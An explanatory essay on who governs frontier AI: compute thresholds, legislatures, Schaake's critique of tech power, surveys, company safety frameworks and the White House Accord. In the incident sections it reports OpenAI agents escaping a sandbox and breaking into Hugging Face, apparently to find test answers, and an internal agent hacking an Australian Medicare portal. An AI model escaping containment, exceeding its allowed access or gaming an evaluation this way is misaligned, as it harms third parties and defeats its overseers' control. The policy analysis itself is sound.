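# Who governs AI: legislators, international coalitions and the rules for frontier models

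## What is frontier AI, and who could set its rules?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model is a very large neural network that a company trains on text, images and computer code and can then put to many uses, from drafting letters to writing software. A company that trains such models is called a frontier developer. A model that led the field two years ago is now ordinary, so the label no longer applies to it. Frontier AI governance concerns who decides what these companies may train, what they must test and whom they must tell when something goes wrong, and who can stop them.

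Few companies do this work. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all American or American-owned. Mistral is French, and several other developers are based in China. Cost keeps the group small, since a large training run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Developers run their newest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. The two incidents described below began with internal models.

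### Why laws count computation

A legislature that wants to regulate frontier models needs a definition that companies can apply before they train a model. Companies cannot measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, but they know roughly how much computation they will use to train it. Laws therefore use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

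As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That falls between the two common thresholds. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, uses 10^26 and adds a revenue test of $500 million a year, as McKay explains in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 32,000 chips reach 10^25 in about nine days and 10^26 in about three months.

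Compute is a crude stand-in for danger. Better training methods get the same ability out of fewer operations, and a developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer on each task. A small model trained on the wrong biology data might worry a regulator more than a large one trained on novels. The threshold works best as a first filter. It picks out the handful of companies worth a closer look and leaves universities and small firms alone. (Some treaty proposals would also use compute to check on training runs.)

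### What each rule-maker can compel

A binding rule is one that a court or regulator can enforce, or a treaty obligation between states. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no court or regulator can enforce as such. Much of what is called AI governance consists of voluntary commitments, and the possible rule-makers differ mainly in their power to make binding rules.

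| Rule-maker | What it can compel | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The conduct of their own staff, and of customers through terms of use | They cannot bind a rival, and management can rewrite its own policy |
| Legislatures | Conduct within their territory and market, through statutes; documents and testimony, through formal subpoenas | They move slowly, and a letter from individual members has no legal force |
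| Executives (presidents, prime ministers, ministries) | The work of their own agencies, what government buys, and whatever existing statutes let them control, such as exports | They generally cannot create new duties for private firms without a statute |
| Regulators and attorneys general | Documents and corrections, with fines for refusal, where a statute provides for them | Conduct that no statute covers |
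| Courts | Obedience to orders, payment of damages and penalties | They wait for someone to bring a case under existing law |
| AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks) | Usually nothing; they test with the developer's consent | A developer can decline |
| Coalitions of states | The conduct of member governments, if those governments sign a treaty | Companies, until members pass national laws; a joint declaration binds nobody |
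| United Nations | The conduct of states, through binding decisions of the Security Council | Any of five permanent members, the United States and China among them, can veto such a decision; General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding |

The line between binding rules and voluntary commitments is not always clear. If a company promises to test its models safely and then misleads customers about whether it does, consumer protection law may apply to the misleading statement, even though no law required the promise. California's attorney general is now trying to use consumer protection law this way against OpenAI.

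### Four tasks, and how aviation does them

Governing a dangerous technology requires setting rules, checking compliance, enforcing the rules, and answering to the people affected. US regulation of passenger aircraft includes all four. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes airworthiness standards under powers from Congress. A manufacturer must demonstrate through analysis and flight tests that a new design meets them, and the FAA checks the evidence before certifying the design. It can later ground every aircraft of that design. The FAA must also explain its decisions to congressional committees and judges, while a separate agency investigates crashes and publishes its findings.

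Aircraft certification can fail, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees, and it grounded the aircraft only after China, the European Union and others had done so. But the FAA could be held responsible and had the legal power to ground the fleet, and Congress rewrote the certification law in 2020. Frontier models have no equivalent of the American type certificate. A developer in the United States decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to train, and whether the computer it tests the model on is secure enough to contain it.

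### The break-in at Hugging Face

That second decision went wrong in July 2026. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which could issue commands on a computer and act on the results without a person approving each step. To measure their ability accurately, OpenAI had given them weaker safeguards than its public products have. It meant to confine the agents to sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without access to the open internet.

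The agents got out through an internal service that fetches software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that they then targeted Hugging Face because it might store the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and some private data. Nobody had instructed them to attack anyone outside the test, and doing so did not improve their scores.

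Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It contained the breach, told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says its own security alert came on 19 July and that it identified the link to Hugging Face the next day. It disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

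OpenAI could have known sooner. One of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, and an outage in early July led to repairs, after which the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company's technical report as a record of several missed warnings. How OpenAI found out is in dispute. California Attorney General Rob Bonta writes in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI's published account credits its own monitoring.

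California's SB 53 was the statute closest to the case, but its reporting duty did not cover the break-in. According to the think tank Brookings, the law requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The law firm O'Melveny puts the penalty for large developers that break the law at up to $1 million per violation. KQED reported that the reporting duty applies to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and leaves out the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The break-in, at a software company, hurt nobody and fell far short of the threshold for catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly committee analysis defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

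OpenAI therefore disclosed the incident voluntarily. Even if the reporting duty had applied, the public might have learned nothing from the report, because the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

That left general law, where the differences in the table above begin to matter. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Members of Congress also demanded key records, "to little avail", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena, a stronger demand for information because a court can enforce it. He announced the subpoena in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative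 Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

Even his subpoenas produced little, according to the complaint. He alleges that OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, while admitting that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 of those incidents public, according to the complaint. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested any of these claims.

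Bonta sued on 16 November under California's Unfair Competition Law and the doctrine of public nuisance, which courts developed for problems such as blocked roads and foul water. He wants an injunction and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalties would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts a great many violations. The injunction could matter far more because it could change how the company tests its models. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified. That may be true, and it is a fair argument for a general rule, which would work better than a lawsuit against one developer.

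### The Medicare portal

The other incident happened earlier but came to light later. OpenAI had set an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time (18 June in some reports), the agent failed to get non-public data from another health body and turned to a web portal run by an agency called Services Australia. The portal publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal public health insurance. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the government said it believed no personal information was involved.

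Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister later tabled in parliament to set out the events hour by hour. Nobody noticed the breach for almost eight weeks. OpenAI's security team had logged it by 12 August, during a review of old agent runs. The company took four more weeks to tell anyone in Australia, and then it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff opened the email about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and that day told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived.

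Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September while in New York for the UN General Assembly. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern". He also conceded that an inquiry would have to examine why the government's systems had not detected the intrusion.

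He could do little more than complain to the chief executive. Services Australia could repair its portal, and the Signals Directorate could help. The police could in principle have investigated a crime, but they told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not, because nobody had formally reported one, according to a press story reposted by HeadTopics as *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same story reports that the agent broke no current law. No Australian regulator was responsible for supervising frontier developers. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government announced in November that it would create one with the power to impose "significant penalties".

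A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened the four weeks in which OpenAI knew and Australia did not, but not the eight weeks before that, when neither knew. Shortening those eight weeks falls under the second task, checking, and would have required someone to watch the agents or the portal at the time.

The comparison with aircraft also fails because a country can't turn an AI agent away at its border. A country that distrusts an American certificate can close its airspace to the aircraft, as many did with the 737 MAX. The agent in the Medicare portal was part of an internal OpenAI experiment, not a product on sale in Australia, so Australia had no point of entry at which to block it. The authorities best placed to supervise the experiment were in the United States, but the server the agent broke into belonged to the Australian government. Most governments are in the same position,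 because companies build frontier models in a few places, while people use them, and agents escape their limits, almost anywhere with an internet connection.

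## Why does Marietje Schaake say that companies hold power that belongs to democracies?

Marietje Schaake has warned for years about situations much like that of an elected prime minister who can do little more than complain to a chief executive. A Dutch politician turned researcher, she sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 for the social-liberal party Democraten 66, working on technology, trade and foreign affairs. She then became international policy director at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center. In *The New Tech Risk Environment*, she also describes her work on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, where she pressed for attention to people in the Global South.

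Schaake's book *The Tech Coup: How to Save Democracy from Silicon Valley* appeared in September 2024. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting the Tech Coup*, that by "coup" she means a grab for power by technology companies, or a loss of power by democratic governments. Her argument covers companies including makers of spyware and microchips as well as the famous platforms, so it needs some adapting before it fits frontier developers.

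### How power moves without a vote

Schaake first argues that companies now do work that used to belong to the state, and her clearest cases come from security. Companies build and guard undersea data cables, and she says some also attack hacker networks in other countries. A Dutch government would need a mandate from parliament to take that kind of offensive action, she told Mazilu (2026) in *INTERVIU EXCLUSIV cu Marietje Schaake, expertă în politici tehnologice la Universitatea Stanford*, but a company does not. She did not name a company or operation, and part of her complaint is that outsiders don't know when such attacks happen.

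Governments then come to depend on the companies. Ukraine's armed forces communicate through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Schaake told Mazilu that Starlink once looked like an opportunity and has become a major vulnerability. Kolbe-Guyot warns in *Book Review* that one company could cripple a military operation and cause deaths by shutting off the service, without any democratic body having a say.

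Dependence on suppliers in turn erodes an agency's knowledge. An agency that buys a service no longer needs staff who could build or inspect it, and the supplier can offer its next product as the solution to the agency's lack of expertise. Schaake gives the example of spyware, some of which can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything, then copy the photos and switch on the microphone. A lawmaker who doesn't know that this is possible will not make a ban a priority. Some companies also deliberately hide information from officials. The Stanford Social Innovation Review retells her account of Greyball, a tool that Uber created in 2014 to show nonexistent cars to people near police stations and the Federal Trade Commission.

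Her fourth premise is that lobbying keeps lawmakers from regulating the companies. She reports that in 2019, 75 percent of the new lobbyists at Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google came from congressional offices, other government jobs or political campaigns. She also counts the money that companies give to universities and think tanks as lobbying, because it shapes what lawmakers believe before any lobbyist visits them.

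Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or legislature serves the industry it is meant to oversee. It doesn't require bribery. An official may go easy on a company because she hopes to work there, because her department could not function without its software, or because everything she knows about the product came from the company. Schaake's premises cover all of these causes, so more honest officials would not be enough to satisfy her.

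Schaake concludes that power over public matters has moved to companies without anyone voting for it. Her book describes technology companies that use shell companies to hide their bids to build data centres and other infrastructure. This makes it hard for residents to debate whether to give up land, because they don't know which company would get it.

That last step is the weakest in the argument, because ministers signed the contracts that made their governments dependent and legislatures chose not to pass laws. Schaake acknowledges this, calling it an "abdication of responsibility" in a passage that Kolbe-Guyot quotes, but an abdication is not a coup. Kolbe-Guyot at first thought "coup" was an overstatement. She changed her mind in early 2025, when Musk, who was unelected, gained the power to end US spending programmes and push out civil servants. Yet an elected president had given Musk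 that role, so her example also involves power that a government gave away.

A more modest version of the conclusion still holds. Voters can take back a power their representatives gave away, as long as the state still has the people and the knowledge to use it. If Schaake is right about dependence and lost knowledge, taking it back becomes harder every year.

Some of her premises fit frontier AI better than others. Frontier developers perform fewer state functions than cloud or satellite companies, but they know far more than any official about what their models are doing, as the Medicare breach showed.

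### What she would change

Schaake's final chapter proposes many remedies, which Kolbe-Guyot sets out in detail. They correspond roughly to the steps of Schaake's argument, as follows.

| Step in the argument | Remedy | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Companies perform public functions | A "public accountability extension" | Transparency laws that bind a government department would also bind a company doing the department's work |
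| Governments depend on companies | Procurement conditions and public alternatives | Agencies would measure their reliance on commercial technology and demand openness from vendors, while governments built some basic digital services themselves |
| Officials lose knowledge | An expert service for legislators, and access for researchers | Parliaments would employ technologists as they now employ lawyers, and academics could test products independently |
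| Lobbying keeps law away | Independent advice and disclosure | Lawmakers would have a source of information other than the industry, and companies would have to publish their investors and project bids |
| Power moves without a vote | The precautionary principle | A product would stay off the market while research on its harms was insufficient, and an expert board would decide which products that covered |

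The expert service is the cheapest of these and probably the easiest to pass. Schaake wants it to explain technology in the context of the laws that members are drafting, much as a parliament's legal service explains the law. The European Parliament could benefit from one. TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* describes a member who received wrong legal advice from an AI tool, which legal experts then spent two days proving wrong. Staff there also see AI-written amendments that cite nonexistent laws. The Parliament is now developing its own AI platform for confidential material, hosted on its own infrastructure, though members will still use ChatGPT and Claude for less sensitive work. The platform is a small example of the public alternatives Schaake has in mind.

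The Stanford Social Innovation Review finds the accountability extension the most promising remedy. It would help when a ministry hires a developer to run a benefits system. It would not have applied to either of OpenAI's 2026 incidents, because the company was running its own experiments rather than working for a government.

The precautionary principle has a similar gap. According to Adeusi's *Unelected Digital Sovereigns?*, Schaake wants governments to vet technology companies' products thoroughly before they go on sale, as they do with pharmaceutical companies. A check at the point of sale would have missed both of those experiments. The comparison with medicine could still work if lawmakers extended it to testing. Drug companies generally need permission to begin trials on people, well before they apply to sell anything. Under an equivalent rule, a frontier developer would need permission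 to run a dangerous test.

Schaake offers little to counter lobbying. Kolbe-Guyot's list includes bans on commercial spyware and data brokers, but nothing that would limit lobbying or stop companies from hiring officials. The Stanford Social Innovation Review complains that Schaake gives little advice on finding the political will to pass any of her proposals. This is a bigger problem for her than for most reformers, because she says companies have captured the people who would have to pass them.

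She also wants laws to state general principles and leave the details to regulators. She told Hendrix that a statute describing a particular technology is out of date by the time it takes effect. That worry is sensible because the leading model changes every few months. But companies have more to gain from capturing a regulator with wide discretion, so this remedy depends on the expert staff and the disclosure rules already being in place.

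Some of this thinking appeared before the book, in *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest* (Mazzucato, Schaake and colleagues, 2022). The paper begins by describing how US government investment from the 1950s onwards paid for much of the early research and infrastructure in computing, from which large technology corporations still benefit. Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, is known for arguing that the state creates markets as well as repairing them, and the paper applies that idea to AI. Governments were competing to support AI innovation in general, with little regard for its purpose. The paper instead proposes a "market-shaping" approach, in which governments use their relationships with companies to steer AI towards public ends.

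This explains why procurement and public alternatives matter so much in Schaake's later list. A government that buys or funds AI can set conditions in a contract without waiting for a new law. Mazzucato has since called for Britain to build public AI infrastructure, from computing power to software, without necessarily replacing everything the big companies own. This approach is less effective with frontier developers, because private capital now funds most of their training runs and a government that is one customer among many can't set the terms.

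### From Big Tech to "Big AI"

Schaake has recently put more emphasis on dependence, especially Europe's. She had already warned in *AI is too important to be monopolised* that a very small number of companies held the computing power, data and talent needed for the most advanced AI, so researchers and smaller businesses would have to rely on them or miss out on the new technology. In *Wo ist unsere Würde?*, Nezik and Zydra's interview with her for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, she calls on European politicians to resist Donald Trump and the technology companies more strongly. The headline refers to Europe's loss of dignity and self-confidence.

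In May 2026 Schaake discussed what she calls the "privatization of policy" with an American legal audience on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the publication Lawfare (Klonick, Frazier and Schaake, 2026). She fears that without urgent intervention the "rule of code" will replace the rule of law, and people will be able to do only what companies have programmed their systems to allow. This is the book's thesis, now with more focus on AI development.

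In November, at a digital governance summit in Bucharest, Schaake told Mazilu that Big Tech is becoming "Big AI" because AI agents that act on people's behalf concentrate power even more, and latecomers find it ever harder to catch up. She would never let AI choose military targets. She would also keep government communication with citizens, and the means for citizens to get wrongs put right, in public hands.

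She then complained that the US government had decided Europeans could not have access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, or to other models that matter for cybersecurity. The example fits awkwardly with her argument in *The Tech Coup* because, by her account, an elected government had the power to refuse. Kolbe-Guyot had noticed that the book gives little attention to Washington's use of American companies to extend its influence abroad. Europeans who rely on an American company also rely on whoever is president of the United States. European voters chose neither the company nor the president, so the democratic complaint stands, but tighter control of companies by their home government would not resolve it.

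Three American companies provide 70% of Europe's cloud infrastructure, according to *Get over your X*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR). How this dependence affects regulation is harder to say. Aerdts, the Dutch state secretary for the digital economy, agrees that Europe must reduce its dependence but denies that it prevents the Netherlands or the EU from regulating AI, as Security.NL's *Staatssecretaris* reports. The EU's AI Act supports her position, since Europe passed it while relying on American clouds. ECFR's concern is enforcement. *Get over your X* describes a hypothetical, not a forecast, in which the White House withholds AI chips until Europe drops its digital rules. The threat of such a cut-off can make officials reluctant to enforce a law that is still on the books.

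Schaake, a former legislator who made her name arguing for rules, concludes that Europe must build as well as regulate. She told Mazilu that rules protecting fundamental principles are legitimate and necessary, but conceded that regulation has not brought Europe to where it should be.

### Are governments any safer?

Governments that take power back from companies might misuse it, and Schaake herself supplies much of the evidence. She writes that lawmakers hesitate to restrict surveillance technology because they want to spy on their citizens, and Western governments have bought Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. China has brought its technology companies firmly under state control and uses them for censorship and repression. Companies also sometimes protect people from governments. After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022 and some states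 began to prosecute abortions, Google started deleting visits to abortion clinics from users' location histories.

Schaake replies that she wants power to be under the rule of law, which binds governments too. Several of her remedies would restrict the state directly, such as the ban on importing commercial spyware. Voters can remove a minister and a court can overrule one, but neither voters nor (in most matters) users can remove a chief executive. However, this principle works only where courts and elections do, and it is weaker for secret activities. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports her view that Pegasus would have been a valuable tool if an accountable agency such as the CIA had developed it, which requires a lot of trust in oversight of the CIA.

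Schaake wants lawmakers to set general principles and expert regulators to apply them, much as Congress leaves aircraft certification to the FAA. Lawmakers then wouldn't need to be technical experts themselves. A critic might reasonably doubt their ability to write rules for neural networks, since in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg had to explain to Senator Orrin Hatch that Facebook made its money from advertising. Regulators would still have to hire experts, though, and Schaake admitted to Hendrix that the EU's new AI Office would struggle to find people with the right skills and pay them enough.

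Companies and their trade associations argue that regulation protects dominant firms. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) quotes the Computer and Communications Industry Association's view that premature rules would "stifle innovation and hinder new entrants". The association represents large companies, but rules can hinder new entrants because compliance takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose complying with a law costs $2 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20%. Large companies can also help to write rules that suit them, which is a form of regulatory capture.

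Schaake usually answers that regulation does not hold back innovation, and she points to China, which has many rules and innovates anyway. That example shows that the two can coexist, but not that the rules have no downsides, and it is weak evidence on whether they favour big companies over small ones. Her better reply, in her writing on monopoly, is that a handful of companies came to dominate frontier AI because chips, data and talent are expensive, before there were any binding rules on frontier models. Compute thresholds also exempt the start-up in the example unless it trains a frontier model. The entrenchment argument therefore supports writing narrow laws rather than having none.

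Consumer choice is only a partial check on these companies, because their products also affect people who did not choose them. Hundreds of millions of people use the products willingly, and someone who dislikes a chatbot can close it. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes this as a common American view and faults Schaake for not blaming the voters who keep electing politicians who do nothing. People do lose something when a rule takes away a product they like, and her precautionary principle would often have that effect. But Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test, and Australians with Medicare cards had no say in whether an agent probed the portal. A citizen who distrusts her tax office's cloud provider cannot pick a different tax office. Schaake made a similar point to Hendrix about jobs, saying that if AI displaces workers, the public will pay for their retraining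 and benefits, including people who never used it.

### Do citizens want lighter rules?

If companies hold power that belongs to the public, it matters whether the public wants it back. In April 2025, researchers led by Sophie Morosoli at the University of Amsterdam surveyed 6,961 people online in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Each country's sample matched its population aged 18 to 70 by age, gender, education and region.

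Respondents chose the three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect. Human rights came first in all six countries. Economic well-being and national security followed, with security ahead in Denmark and the Netherlands and well-being ahead in the other four. Technological innovation also drew substantial support, most of all in Japan, South Africa and the United States.

The researchers also asked how far people agreed with six statements. Respondents generally rejected the idea that companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions, and they wanted government to decide when AI is safe. They thought developers should design AI to be safe and respect users' rights, users should be able to complain, and citizens should have a part in the design. They also thought only high-risk AI systems should be regulated. AlgoSoc adds that many respondents were ambivalent about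 how they wanted AI to be regulated.

Morosoli sees in this a clear mismatch between what governments are doing and what people want (University of Amsterdam, *There is a mismatch between what governments decide on AI regulation*, 2025). Her conclusion goes somewhat beyond what respondents were asked. None of the six statements covered whether existing rules should be looser, or what people would give up to keep them. People could support regulating only high-risk systems and still want some rules cut. People also tend to agree with survey statements that sound reasonable, and supporting a right to complain requires no sacrifice from them. The survey's most convincing result is that they rejected freedom for companies, because they had to disagree with a statement to do so, and a tendency to agree can't explain that.

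Other polls did pose a trade-off. In 2025, YouGov asked people in seven EU countries whether effective regulation or encouraging development mattered more. Between 55% and 73% chose regulation, and 11% to 20% chose development, according to Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz (2025). By September 2026, a Politico poll was asking about a pause in AI development. In each of six Western countries, 45% to 51% supported a pause and 30% to 40% preferred to continue, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports that 82% of EU citizens want less reliance on technology from outside the EU.

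A government gets a mandate when voters choose it knowing what it intends to do, and a survey cannot supply that mandate. Some of the people who told Morosoli's team that they wanted government oversight had presumably voted for Donald Trump five months earlier. Opinions also depend on the details. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries, in which demand for strict rules on workplace AI fell sharply if the technology created new jobs alongside the losses.

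The six-country survey is better evidence on who should decide than on how strict the rules should be. That supports Schaake's case, which is mainly about who decides, but it helps her less on which public body should do it. In all 11 countries that Social Europe covers, majorities favoured an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Voters would not elect the people who run such an authority, and would depend on their legislature to hold it to account.

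## How far do AI companies' own promises work as rules?

Most people in Morosoli's survey did not want companies to develop AI free of government restrictions. For now, though, developers write most of the detailed rules for training and testing frontier models themselves. They do so mainly in safety frameworks, written policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them.

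Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, to promise that each would publish a framework. According to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks.

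### From threshold to release

A framework starts with a capability threshold, a description of an ability so dangerous that any model with it needs stronger safeguards. Staff test each new model for that ability. If the model has it, or if the tests can't rule it out, the company applies the safeguards the framework prescribes. Management then decides whether those safeguards are good enough to release the model.

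Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One of its thresholds concerned models that could significantly help a person with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The tests did not settle whether Opus 4 could do this, so Anthropic treated the model as if it could. Before releasing it, the company applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which included software that blocks dangerous answers about weapons and tighter security against theft of the model.

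Anthropic wrote this threshold, chose the tests and safeguards, and decided to release the model. For an aircraft, the FAA would have written the standard and checked the evidence. Outsiders can have some influence, since the 16 companies agreed in 2024 to take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and developers often invite outside testers. But no regulator has to approve a change to the framework. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from that year. Anthropic does publish marked-up copies of most of the recent versions, so anyone can see what it has changed.

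### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The biggest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Under the original policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

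Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) puts more weight on disclosure. It provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap and for Risk Reports, with rules on what Anthropic may redact, how it selects external reviewers and what access they get. It also separates Anthropic's commitments from its recommendations for the industry.

MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian summary of Anthropic's announcement, gives the company's reasons. Capability thresholds had proved less clear than Anthropic expected, as the Opus 4 tests illustrate. Regulation was moving slowly, and one company could hardly meet the requirements of the higher safety levels alone. The last reason is plausible, because protecting a model from a hostile state's intelligence service probably requires a government's help.

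The new condition about competitors also rests on the argument that a company that pauses alone loses customers and influence while most of the danger remains. Suppose five companies are each about to train a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. If one company pauses, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8%. If that company was the most careful of the five, its pause reduces the risk even less.

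A critic can use the same numbers against Anthropic, because a fall of almost two percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe matters a lot. If all five companies make the same excuse, nobody pauses and the chance stays at 9.6%. In a close race hardly anyone has a significant lead, so the new condition would excuse Anthropic from pausing when a pledge to pause matters most. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has such a lead. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

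I think the critics have the better argument about how strong the promise is. Anthropic can fairly defend the change as honest, since a company that wouldn't stop while its rivals carried on shouldn't claim that it would. But the new condition is hard to reconcile with the promise that Anthropic and 15 other companies made in 2024. The version the British government announced had no exception for competition. Neither government has a legal means of holding Anthropic to that promise.

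### Could the companies slow down together?

If a company that paused alone would fall too far behind its competitors, companies might agree to slow down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something close to this on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for the others. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

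Coordination would deal with the five-company problem, but companies can't easily coordinate by themselves. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, so a joint slowdown might need a government's permission. Some of the industry also doesn't want one. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued later that month that safe deployment was each company's responsibility, not a matter for a coordinated pause. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down. Days later, however, Huang said that if the labs could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down".

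Embedded evaluators would be easier to arrange. They could watch a model during training and internal testing, a stage that tests of the finished product don't cover. Both of OpenAI's 2026 incidents began at that stage. But OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the tests continued. An outsider who saw the same signs would have helped only if they had the authority to stop the tests or the freedom to warn somebody. The value of the pledges therefore depends on the evaluators' contracts: whom they report to, what they may publish and whether the company can dismiss them.

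Amodei has since published a second part of the essay. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse counts it among the latest statements from Anthropic and OpenAI on how AI should be regulated.

### The White House Accord

Outside evaluation is also part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

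Each company promised four layers of control, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
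3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The third layer is a form of independent audit, a check of a developer's claims by a body the developer does not control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves.

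An audit can work even if the company picks and pays the auditor. Companies on American stock exchanges do this every year with their accounts, but the law sets requirements for those audits, a public board inspects the auditing firms, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to show the findings to the public or a regulator, or to tell the victim of an incident. The Accord would therefore not have shortened the four weeks in which OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and Australia did not.

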